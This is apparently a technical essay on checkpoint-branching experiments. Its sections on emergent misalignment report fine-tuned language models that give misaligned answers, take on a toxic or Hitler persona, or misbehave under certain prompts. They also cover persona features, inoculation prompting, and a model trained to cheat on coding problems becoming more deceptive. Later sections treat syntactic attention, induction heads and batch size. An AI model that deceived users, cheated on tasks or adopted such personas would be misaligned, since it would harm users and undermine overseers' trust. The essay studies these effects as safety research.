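All of these models branch from the same parent, the released checkpoint. Restoring it is simple because fine-tuning each branch normally starts with a fresh optimizer and its own schedule. Rerunning the fine-tuning with new seeds tests how much the order of the examples matters, but testing another parent requires another released model.

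### Insecure code and its controls

In 2025, Betley and colleagues used this design to discover emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in other contexts. They fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in response to questions unrelated to code.

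Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe the two control datasets:

| Fine-tuning set | User's request | Response | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding task | Flawed code | |
| Secure | The same task | Secure code | Any fine-tuning on code causes the trait |
| Educational | Asks for flawed code for a legitimate purpose | The same flawed code | Flawed code causes the trait, whatever the request |

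Neither control model became broadly misaligned in the original tests. The secure set therefore rules out the coding tasks themselves as the cause, along with the damage that any fine-tuning can do to a model's safety training. The educational set seemed to show that flawed code alone is not enough to cause broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model becomes broadly misaligned only when the flawed code implies bad intentions.

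The measured size of the effect depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but only 6% were on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is a better guide to how far the trait had spread.

### The educational control under matching prompts

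The educational set, used as a control, can also produce misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, on the educational and secure sets, with seven seeds each. They sampled 100 answers to each of the eight questions. Both groups gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. But when they placed each question inside a note about preparing materials for a class, the educational models gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, while the rate for the secure models stayed near zero.

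The flawed code did affect the educational models, but the trait appeared mainly in contexts that resembled their training. The original comparison did not show this because the evaluation questions lacked the extra text that came with every educational request. A fairer design would test every branch under every kind of prompt used in training. The result also depends on the parent model, since GPT-4o models trained on the educational set gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the class note.

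### Twelve other parents

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the comparison of insecure and secure code on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, using two seeds for each dataset, for a total of 48 branches. They trained each branch on 5,400 examples, then had it complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, and the effect is the secure branch's average score minus the insecure branch's.

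Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (3.1 and 4.4 points) and Qwen3-235B (1.0 and 1.2 points) showed a significant effect with both seeds. Three other models showed one with a single seed, and seven with neither. Counting significant seeds is a crude summary, though. Llama-3.1-70B's effects of 0.99 and 2.06 points were in the same direction, but only the larger was significant. Reporting an average with an interval across seeds would describe this model better than calling it "inconsistent".

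Fine-tuning tended to affect larger models more, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 12 models and GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold of about 200 billion weights, but I doubt it applies beyond their setup. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, with 32 billion weights, was among the most affected models in the original work. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models they trained became more misaligned on the same test. Some of the test sentences concern harm and safety, so part of that effect is the behaviour the models were taught.

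### Bad advice and a persona feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the design to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each area they made one set of correct answers, one of obviously wrong answers and one of subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on each set with three seeds gives 72 branches, plus six for secure and insecure code.

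Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, but correct answers to the same questions did not, so the subject of the questions can't explain the difference. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the trait doesn't depend on weakening that training.

Another possible explanation is that the fine-tuned model copied traces of a misaligned writer, because a language model had been instructed to write the wrong answers. To test this, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model o3-mini, rewarding inaccurate answers that it generated itself. o3-mini also became misaligned, so misalignment can arise without copying another writer. The amounts of misalignment are harder to compare, because the researchers evaluated each run at the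 latest checkpoint where the model was still mostly coherent, which could come at a different step in each run.

They then looked for features behind the trait, using a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer:

1. They measured how much each of 2.1 million features rose after fine-tuning, on 44 evaluation questions, and kept the 1,000 features that rose most.
2. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations and recorded which ones made its answers misaligned.
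3. They subtracted the directions in the misaligned models to see whether the answers improved.

Ten features stood out. The strongest, which the researchers call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in this feature also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

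The dictionary came from pretraining data, which suggests that the feature existed before fine-tuning and that the bad answers strengthened it. The researchers propose that playing such a character makes the wrong answers more likely, so training rewards playing it, and the model also picks up the character's other habits. Like ablation, steering a finished model this way doesn't show whether the trait needed the feature to form.

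The finding extends beyond GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models, and steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a million web documents for texts linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This search suggests where the features came from, but only retraining without those stories would test it.

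### Mixing good and bad data

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared once 75% of the code was insecure or 25% of the health advice was wrong. The toxic persona feature had already risen at 5% incorrect answers, when the misalignment score was still zero.

Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, using three to six seeds per mixture. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to plain questions were misaligned. But when a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) asked for answers formatted as a Python string, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%.

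The filler probably explains why the plain questions gave such different results. In a mixture of secure and insecure code, the same kind of request sometimes gets a good answer and sometimes a bad one, but when the filler is conversation, the model can learn to answer badly around code and well everywhere else. Dubiński and colleagues support this with another experiment, in which they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

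In a mixture of fixed size, adding good examples also means removing bad ones. Training a branch on only the 300 bad examples from a mixture that is 5% bad would show whether the good examples counteract the bad ones or just replace them, although that training run would also be much shorter.

### Reversing the trait

Fine-tuning a misaligned model again creates a second branch from the first. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their insecure-code model on secure code, and misalignment fell to 0.1% within 35 steps of four examples each. When they used correct health advice instead, it fell to 0.5%, so the new data did not have to cover the same subject as the data that caused the misalignment.

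Most of the trait seems to go away, but perhaps not all of it. Dubiński and colleagues trained insecure-code models on up to 10,000 helpful conversations, again with three seeds. Afterwards the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but with the Python-string prompt 0.41% of their answers were still misaligned. That is about ten of 2,400 answers, since three models each answered eight questions 100 times. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

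The speed of the reversal may also depend on an accidental difference between datasets. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The model recovered after only 40 safe examples and then resisted the second round of risky advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again.

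Datasets "matched in form" need to match in length as well as subject, and probably in tone and layout. A placebo branch trained further on long but irrelevant answers would show how much of a recovery comes from length alone.

### When the trait appears and when it becomes fixed

Schreiber and Goldstein also evaluated checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, which lasted about 40 steps. In each of the seven runs with a significant effect, they looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure branch was not significantly worse than the secure one. At that checkpoint, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average, so stopping early could keep most of the skill without the trait.

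The timing varied with the seed, and for Qwen3-235B the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. "Safe" means only that the test found no significant difference, so a weak or conditional trait could already have been present. In training on medical advice, misalignment appeared after about 39% of the task learning, so stopping early would not help much.

These measurements show when a trait becomes visible. Finding out when it becomes hard to remove requires branching from several fine-tuning checkpoints. An experimenter could save checkpoints from an insecure-code run at steps 4, 8, 16 and 32, then train a copy of each on secure code of the same length for the same number of steps. If the trait disappears from the early copies but persists in the later ones under code-related prompts, it became hard to remove somewhere between those checkpoints. Schreiber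 and Goldstein tested their checkpoints without training them further, and Rao and colleagues switched datasets only at the end of each phase, so neither experiment shows when a trait becomes hard to remove.

### The same responses with a different prompt

Inoculation prompting adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and leaves every response unchanged. The experimenter then tests the model without the instruction. In the simplest case that *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports, GPT-4.1 was trained on math problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model did both. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English during testing, still often in capitals.

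The researchers think that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model. The loss on a token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$, and its slope with respect to that token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

Suppose the model starts an answer in Spanish with probability 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The instruction then reduces the push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.05, about twentyfold, while the push towards capitals stays strong. Adam rescales updates, but it can't restore the balance between the two pushes, so the model mainly learns capitals.

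Tan and colleagues then trained on insecure code and two other datasets that cause emergent misalignment, with three seeds per setting. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced misalignment for all three datasets. For insecure code, a prompt with a warning that the model's code often has a subtle error also reduced misalignment. A placebo prompt with nearly the same wording but no mention of errors did not, so the effect depends on the prompt's meaning.

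Researchers tested this more directly in two stages. They first taught a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then fine-tuned it on capitalised Spanish answers with one of these names in the prompt. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, although the phrase has no connection to Spanish in an ordinary model. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than a direct instruction to use capitals, and the reason is unclear.

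If the explanation is right, a prompt that brings out the trait more strongly before training should also suppress it more afterwards. A parallel paper by Wichers and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found this pattern. In one test, inoculation prompting let a model learn to be playful from answers that were both playful and brief, with almost no increase in brevity. But *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts meant to prevent emergent misalignment often fail to bring out the trait, possibly because the untrained model refuses. Unless experimenters check for this before training, they may blame the method when the prompt was at fault.

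Inoculation also tends to confine a trait to certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The models gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the same words had no such effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code.

The random seed made a large difference in a related experiment, in which the data gave GPT-4.1 a hidden Hitler persona. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers to a specially formatted question. Inoculation suppressed this in nine of ten models. But under the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the nine never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. The researchers left the tenth model out of these later tests, so the results describe only successful inoculations. With one failure in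 ten, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is 0.3% to 45%.

### Removing suspected data and retraining

In the experiments described so far, researchers added data they suspected would cause a trait. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) instead starts from a trait that appeared in ordinary training. The 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 chat model refuses a harmful request but sometimes complies if the user adds a harmless instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

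OLMo 2 acquired this habit during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. The model almost never complied before that stage, so the checkpoint from before DPO is a natural branch point. Xiao and Aranguri used the model's activations to rank all 378,341 pairs by how closely the difference between the two responses resembled the change in behaviour. Many of the top pairs were mislabelled, with a harmful answer marked as preferred over a refusal.

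They removed the top-ranked pairs, or switched which response was preferred, and repeated the whole DPO stage from the earlier checkpoint. Placebo branches received the same treatment on random pairs. The unmodified data gave a harmful response rate of 7.6% on 120 test prompts, with 100 answers to each. The modified data gave these rates:

| Pairs changed | Random removed | Top-ranked removed | Random switched | Top-ranked switched |
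|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.8% | 5.1% | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| 12,000 | 8.2% | 3.3% | 5.2% | 6.3% |
| 30,000 | 6.7% | 2.9% | 5.0% | 1.7% |

Switching 30,000 top-ranked pairs lowered the rate by 78% compared with the original data, but the placebo, switching random pairs, already lowered it by 35%. Compared with the placebo, targeted switching lowered the rate by 67%. At 12,000 pairs, random switching lowered the rate more than targeted switching did.

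The published intervals come from resampling the test prompts, so they leave out chance differences between training runs. The original run and the three random removals give a rough idea of those differences, because removing random pairs should do little. Their rates have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and the fall to 2.9% is about six times as large, so it is very unlikely to be noise. Smaller gaps between ranking methods are less clear. Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by a language model that rated toxicity gave 3.6%, and a second run of each method could easily reverse the order of 2.9% and 3.6%.

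Xiao and Aranguri also removed every pair whose preferred response came from one of four over-represented source models. With the best ranking method, the rate fell to 1.2%. They compared this result only with the original data, so part of the improvement could come from removing so many pairs or from removing those models' style.

### Adapters and full post-training

Many of these experiments train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) and leave the original weights frozen. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapter adds a product of two thin matrices:

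$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the change can have, and $\alpha$ sets its scale. A 5,000 × 5,000 matrix has 25 million weights. A rank-32 adapter for it has 320,000, and a rank-1 adapter has 10,000.

An adapter might favour broad traits, because one general change such as "give bad answers" fits into a few directions more easily than many separate changes. Rao and colleagues saw misalignment with both rank 1 and rank 32, so it doesn't require the lowest rank. But their two settings also differed in scale, learning rate and which parts of the model had adapters, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of rank. Neither setting shows what full fine-tuning would do. A direct test would use both adapters and full fine-tuning on secure and insecure code, with several seeds each, and compare the two methods once they lead to insecure code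 equally often. Comparing them after equal numbers of steps could make faster learning look like broader generalisation.

The narrow data are probably a bigger obstacle than the adapters. Full post-training covers many tasks at once, whereas a trait from a single-topic dataset may be unusually strong and easy to find, like the activation traces described earlier. Wang and colleagues trained a model on real coding problems in a way that taught it to cheat, and it became more deceptive without becoming broadly misaligned, though its toxic persona feature still became slightly more active. They also warn that longer training may change a model's activations too much for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and suggest crosscoders instead.

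Some evidence comes from full-scale training. Dubiński and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found emergent misalignment in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning and substantially reduced it with inoculation prompting. Later safety training left a model misaligned only in some contexts, much like the small fine-tuned models.

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers, while most fine-tuning data come from another source. To test whether this matters, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt and either its own answers or those of a Qwen model. When they repeated that prompt in testing, 11.6% of answers were misaligned after training on GPT-4.1's own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Training on a model's own answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not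 in Qwen3-32B, so fine-tuning on another model's answers may overstate the risk for some parent models but not others.

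## What do branches with a changed loss or hyperparameter show?

Editing the training data can change a feature and a behaviour together without showing whether one causes the other, as with induction heads and in-context learning in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. To find out, the experimenter has to stop the feature from forming while the model trains on the same texts, which requires changing the loss or the activations.

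### Crossing a data change with a block

The full experiment needs four groups of branches from one checkpoint, one for each combination of original or edited data with the feature free to form or blocked. Suppose the researchers in the bracket example add a penalty that keeps the open-bracket feature from forming after step 20,000. They train enough branches in each group to make noise negligible and measure how often the model closes brackets correctly.

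| | Feature free to form | Feature blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Code kept | 90% | 68% |
| Code replaced | 62% | 60% |

Replacing the code costs 28 points when the feature can form and 8 points when it can't. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

$$I = (90 - 62) - (68 - 60) = 20$$

So 20 of the 28 points depend on the feature, and training on code adds the other 8 in some other way. If both blocked groups had scored 60%, the whole effect would have depended on the feature. If they had still differed by 28 points, the feature would have been a by-product of training on code.

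A large interaction can also come from a block that damages the model too much. A harsher penalty might have lowered both blocked groups to 50% because the model could no longer close brackets at all. The interaction would then be 28, but it would not be evidence about the feature. A placebo block, which applies an equally strong penalty to an unrelated feature under both kinds of data, would reveal this problem.

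The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. On the log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the feature accounts for 80% of the effect instead of 71%. The interaction is noisier than an ordinary difference because it combines four averages rather than two. If all the branches are independent and equally noisy, each group needs twice as many branches to measure the interaction as precisely as an ordinary difference.

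### Penalising syntactic attention

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) blocked syntactic attention throughout the pretraining of BERT, a model that learns by predicting hidden words. Syntactic attention means that some of the model's attention heads focus on grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object. In ordinary training it appears abruptly, and the model's scores on grammar tests rise soon afterwards.

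The researchers parsed the training text and added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{linked}} \Big( \max_h \alpha^h_{ij} + \max_h \alpha^h_{ji} \Big)$$

$\alpha^h_{ij}$ is head $h$'s attention from word $i$ to word $j$. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative one rewards it. Each setting had three seeds. The grammar test, BLiMP, checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one, so guessing would give 50%.

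| Syntactic attention | Loss, step 100,000 | Grammar, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | Grammar, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Penalised to step 3,000 | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Penalizing syntactic attention made the model worse at predicting words, which might explain its lower grammar scores. But rewarding syntactic attention hurt word prediction even more and left grammar scores intact, so a higher loss doesn't necessarily lower them. Chen and colleagues also found that when they shifted the timing of syntactic attention, grammar scores still rose after it did. Together these results make a fairly good case that syntactic attention, or something closely tied to it, supports grammar.

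The paper's claim that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical ability is too strong. The penalised models still scored well above 50%, so they had learned some grammar without it. The estimates are also imprecise. At step 300,000, the penalised and ordinary models differed by 13 points, but each average had a standard error of 5 points.

Correlations alone would not have revealed the effect. Across the 25 MultiBERTs, which differ only in random seed, syntactic attention did not correlate with grammar scores. All 25 models had developed it, and small differences in its strength may not matter once it is present.

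Syntactically linked words tend to be close together, and the penalised models attended less to nearby words in general. A useful control, which is missing, would penalise attention to unlinked words at the same distances. This would show whether the models' grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention or just on attention to neighbouring words.

### Releasing the penalty at different times

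The last row of the table comes from runs that dropped the penalty at different steps. Each is effectively a branch from the penalised run, trained with the ordinary loss from that step on.

When the penalty was removed at step 3,000, syntactic attention appeared sooner and rose more sharply than in ordinary training. The loss was slightly lower than in ordinary training at step 100,000, but the two were equal by step 300,000. Removing the penalty much later was less successful, and syntactic attention never rose sharply. Removing it around step 6,000, when the penalised run was changing rapidly, produced the worst models on every measure.

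Models released later had less time to recover before step 100,000, so Chen and colleagues also measured each one 50,000 steps after its release and found the same overall pattern. This control is useful for any experiment that lifts a treatment at different times, but the models then differ in total training.

### Clamping part of a mechanism

An experimenter can also supply a perfect version of a feature from the start, instead of blocking it, and see how the rest of the network learns. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by clamping activations, which means fixing them at chosen values throughout training.

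The network was a two-layer, attention-only transformer. It received two labelled images and a third image of the same class as one of them, and had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random between examples, so the network couldn't memorise them. Accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time, then jumped to almost 100% as induction heads formed.

A simple model shows why such a jump might occur. Suppose that success depends on the product of three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$. Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate

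$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1 - abc)\, bc$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, because each part helps little until the other two work. Clamping $b$ and $c$ at 1 raises the rate about ninetyfold, to 0.9, and $a$ approaches 1 along a smooth curve with no plateau. A jump that disappears under a clamp therefore suggests that the clamped parts were delaying the rest.

Singh and colleagues applied this test to the induction mechanism. The jump took about 200,000 iterations in ordinary training, but about 75,000 when they clamped the whole output of the first layer, which carries information about the previous token. When they fixed an induction head's attention on the correct label, the network learned to copy that label smoothly. They concluded that three parts develop together: passing on the previous token, matching it, and copying the label.

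Testing saved checkpoints would have given a misleading answer. The researchers also corrected the attention pattern in each checkpoint from an ordinary run before measuring the loss, and copying then appeared to improve suddenly. But copying had been delayed during that run because it depended on the other parts, and correcting the attention afterwards can't undo that delay.

### Clamps combined with different data

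Singh and colleagues also came close to the two-by-two design by changing the data under different clamps. Using more image classes or more labels delayed the induction heads. To find out why, they trained matching and copying separately, clamping the other parts each time.

| Change in the data | Full network | Matching alone | Copying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More classes | Delayed | Delayed | Little change |
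| More labels | Delayed | Little change | Delayed |

More classes therefore delay the heads in the full network by making matching harder, while more labels delay them by making copying harder. Without clamps, editing the data would have shown only that both changes delay the heads.

Clamps have side effects. When the researchers made every first-layer head attend to the previous token, learning became much slower, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. Their clamp on the first layer also made the task slightly easier, because it gave the second layer the previous and current tokens separately instead of mixed together.

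The results also depend on what the experimenter holds fixed. Copying the first-layer weights from a trained network worked well if that network had started from the same initial weights, but learning was much slower if it had not. The first layer performed the same function in both cases but represented its results in different directions, which the second layer had to learn to use. A branching experiment that reuses a trained component should therefore take it from a run with the same parent.

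### Ablation and steering during fine-tuning

If a feature has a known direction, the experimenter can ablate that direction throughout fine-tuning and then test the model without the ablation. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) call this concept ablation fine-tuning. They applied it to emergent misalignment, removing directions they had judged to be related to the unwanted behaviour. Misaligned answers became about ten times rarer, although the fine-tuning data stayed the same. Unlike steering a finished model, this method tests whether the trait can develop without those directions.

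*Persona Vectors* (2025) describes the opposite intervention, which adds the direction of an unwanted trait to the activations during fine-tuning. The method finds this direction by comparing activations when a model shows the trait and when it doesn't. Adding the direction during training and leaving it out afterwards reduced the growth of traits such as sycophancy, and harmed general ability less than subtracting it from the finished model. This may work for the same reason as inoculation prompting, with the vector rather than the prompt supplying the trait.

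Another explanation is that the model learns to cancel the vector. Suppose a model starts at 0 on some trait and a value of 5 best fits the fine-tuning data. If the vector adds 5 during training, the model has nothing left to learn, so it scores 0 once the vector is removed. But if the data are neutral and 0 fits best, the model learns to subtract 5 to offset the vector, and it scores −5 without it. A low score after steering could mean that the trait never grew or that the model learned to counteract the vector.

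The two-by-two design separates these explanations by including neutral data with and without the vector. If steering also lowers the trait on neutral data, at least part of its effect is cancellation. A random vector of the same length is a good control, because adding any constant vector during training might disturb what the model learns.

### Reweighting the loss token by token

The loss can also weight some tokens more than others. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, used this to control induction heads in a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. They trained four new models from the start for each weighting, rather than branching from a checkpoint, so the results concern a change that lasts for the whole of training.

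They first estimated how strongly each token in the training data affects each of the model's 16 attention heads. The main pattern of interest, the second principal component of these estimates, picked out tokens that continue a repeated sequence. If $z$ is a token's value on this component, its weight in the loss was

$$w(z) = \begin{cases} r & z < -2 \\ 1 + (r-1)\,\dfrac{-z}{2} & -2 \le z \le 0 \\ 1 & z > 0 \end{cases}$$

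with $r$ set to 0, 1, 2 or 4. A token with $z = -1$, for example, gets a weight of 2.5 when $r$ is 4. The models with $r = 1$ are the controls, and they trained on the same data with every weight equal to 1.

With $r = 0$, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With $r = 2$ or $r = 4$, they formed earlier and became stronger. The control models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with $r = 4$ often had three.

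The masking in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* only delayed the induction heads, but it left plenty of repetition in the other texts. Setting $r$ to 0 throughout training removes the reward for continuing the clearest repeated sequences, even though they remain in the model's input. Induction heads can then do little to lower the loss.

The change affected more than induction. All the altered models had a higher loss than the control on the original data, and the model with $r = 0$ had the highest. Its heads also responded differently to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. Part of this increase in loss may come from how weighting redistributes training. If a tenth of tokens have four times the usual weight, the others supply only $0.9/1.3$, or 69%, of the total weight instead of 90%. Because Adam scales its steps to the size of the gradients, the model then learns less from those other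 tokens.

The experiment did not include a placebo run that reweighted an equal number of random tokens. Adding one would take relatively little computation, since estimating the tokens' effects, by far the largest step, took about 500 times as much as training the model once.

### Choosing between two solutions

In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet used a similar analysis to select training examples. Small transformers learned to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training set contained no badly nested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore get every training example right by counting alone, and only its answers on the missing strings could show whether it had learned to count or to check the nesting.

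One experiment compared 100 models trained on each of three datasets. On the original data, the models judged the missing strings correctly 31% of the time on average, and most had learned to count. Adding strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses lowered the average to 0.4%, and every model learned to count. Adding strings whose counts were nearly equal raised the average to 50%. The added strings broke both the counting rule and the nesting rule, so they gave the models no direct evidence about which rule to use.

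The theory predicted both changes but was wrong about the reason for one of them. According to the theory, training favours the solution that constrains the weights less. The nearly equal strings were supposed to make the counting solution constrain the weights more, but measurements showed that they made both solutions constrain the weights less, especially the nesting solution. A correct prediction of the result therefore doesn't confirm the mechanism, which has to be measured separately.

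### Branches with different batch sizes

A hyperparameter branch keeps the data and the form of the loss but changes a setting such as the batch size. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) used such branches in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* to find the critical batch size, which is the largest batch a model can use before it starts to learn less from each token.

They took checkpoints from OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights and trained several branches from each. A branch multiplied the usual batch size by $k$ and the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$, then trained on 2 billion tokens. The critical batch size was the largest one whose final loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch. With 1,024 documents of 4,096 tokens in the usual batch, the branches compare as follows:

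| Batch size | Documents per batch | Learning rate | Steps for 2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1,024 | 1.00 | 477 |
| Doubled | 2,048 | 1.41 | 238 |
| Four times | 4,096 | 2.00 | 119 |
| Eight times | 8,192 | 2.83 | 60 |

The critical batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, then levelled off at around 4,096 documents. It changed in a similar way in both models. A popular shortcut that estimates it from the variation between gradients gave values several orders of magnitude too low.

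The learning-rate rule follows from Adam's update formula. Ignoring the averaging over steps, the helpful movement in one step is about $\eta\mu/\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$, where $\mu$ is the average gradient and $\sigma$ is its noise. A branch with four times the batch size has half the $\sigma$, and the rule doubles its learning rate. If $\mu$ was $0.1\sigma$ before the change, each step now makes 3.9 times as much progress, which almost makes up for taking a quarter as many steps. If $\mu$ was equal to $\sigma$, each step makes only 2.5 times as much, and the branch loses over a third of its progress. The critical batch size lies between these extremes, where noise stops being the main limit on progress.

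The measurement depends on a tolerance of 0.01, which Merrill and colleagues chose arbitrarily and suggest replacing with a statistical test. That test would require several branches at each batch size to show how much the loss varies by chance. Changing the batch size also causes a temporary spike in the loss, so a longer branch might recover further and give a larger critical batch size. The method assumes a branch that has caught up after 2 billion tokens will not fall behind again.

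They checked the practical value of the result with three full runs of the smaller model. One run doubled its batch size twice, after 168 billion and 503 billion tokens. The other two kept a constant batch size, one small and one large. Each run trained on 608 billion tokens, then on 50 billion more while the learning rate fell to zero. Lower numbers are better in the last two columns.

| Batch size | Steps saved | Final training loss | Error on question answering (bits per byte) |
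|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.549 | 1.000 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.543 | 1.008 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.551 | 1.019 |

The run with a growing batch had a slightly lower loss than the small-batch run but did slightly worse on question answering. Each schedule was run only once, so either difference could be noise. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a later, larger use of the method, in which a 23-billion-weight model's batch grew from 1 million to 24 million tokens in six increases, with the same square-root rule.

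### Faster learning or different learning

Changing a hyperparameter usually also changes the effective amount of training. A branch with twice the learning rate may move about twice as far in a useful direction in the same number of steps. If a feature forms sooner in that branch, the higher rate may simply have sped up training.

Weight decay has a similar effect over longer periods. AdamW multiplies each weight by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, so the influence of an old update fades over roughly $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps. With a learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight decay of 0.1, this is 20,000 steps. If the batch size grows fourfold and the learning rate doubles, the period falls to 10,000 steps, but those steps cover twice as much text as the original 20,000. A change in batch size therefore changes how long the model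 retains what it learned from a text, unless the experimenter also doubles the weight decay.

No single rule can match everything, but these choices avoid the most common mistakes:

| Setting changed | What to keep the same | When to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Order of the texts and number of tokens, with the learning rate scaled by $\sqrt{k}$ for Adam | After equal numbers of tokens, once the initial spike has passed |
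| Learning rate | Batches and number of steps | After an identical final cooldown, at equal tokens and at equal loss |
| Weight decay | Batches, learning rates and number of steps | After equal numbers of steps, in branches long compared with $1/(\eta\lambda)$ |

Comparing branches at equal loss helps separate how fast a model learns from what it learns. Suppose the open-bracket feature forms at step 26,000 in the control branch and at step 23,000 in a branch with a higher learning rate. If the loss is 2.80 in both branches when the feature forms, the higher rate probably just sped up training. If the faster branch already has the feature at a loss of 2.90, the higher rate has also changed the order in which the model learns things. The experimenter should give copies of both checkpoints the same short cooldown before comparing their losses.

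Training progress can be measured by quantities other than loss. Chen and colleagues plotted the development of syntactic attention against the size of the weights, their distance from their initial values, and the length of the path they took during training. Syntactic attention still jumped on all three scales, so the jump was not caused by the optimizer suddenly taking longer steps.

### When the network builds a substitute

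A blocked network keeps training, so it may find another way to do the same job. In Singh and colleagues' fully trained network, removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only about 1 point, because the other heads compensated. They also trained the network from the start with only one of its eight second-layer heads active. Whichever head they kept, the network eventually learned the task almost perfectly, though later than usual. Blocking one particular head during training would therefore only have delayed learning.

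The substitute can also work differently from the original. When training penalized syntactic attention, BERT learned to use distant words earlier than in ordinary training, and it briefly predicted words better than the ordinary model. Chen and colleagues think that the two strategies compete and that blocking one lets the other develop sooner.

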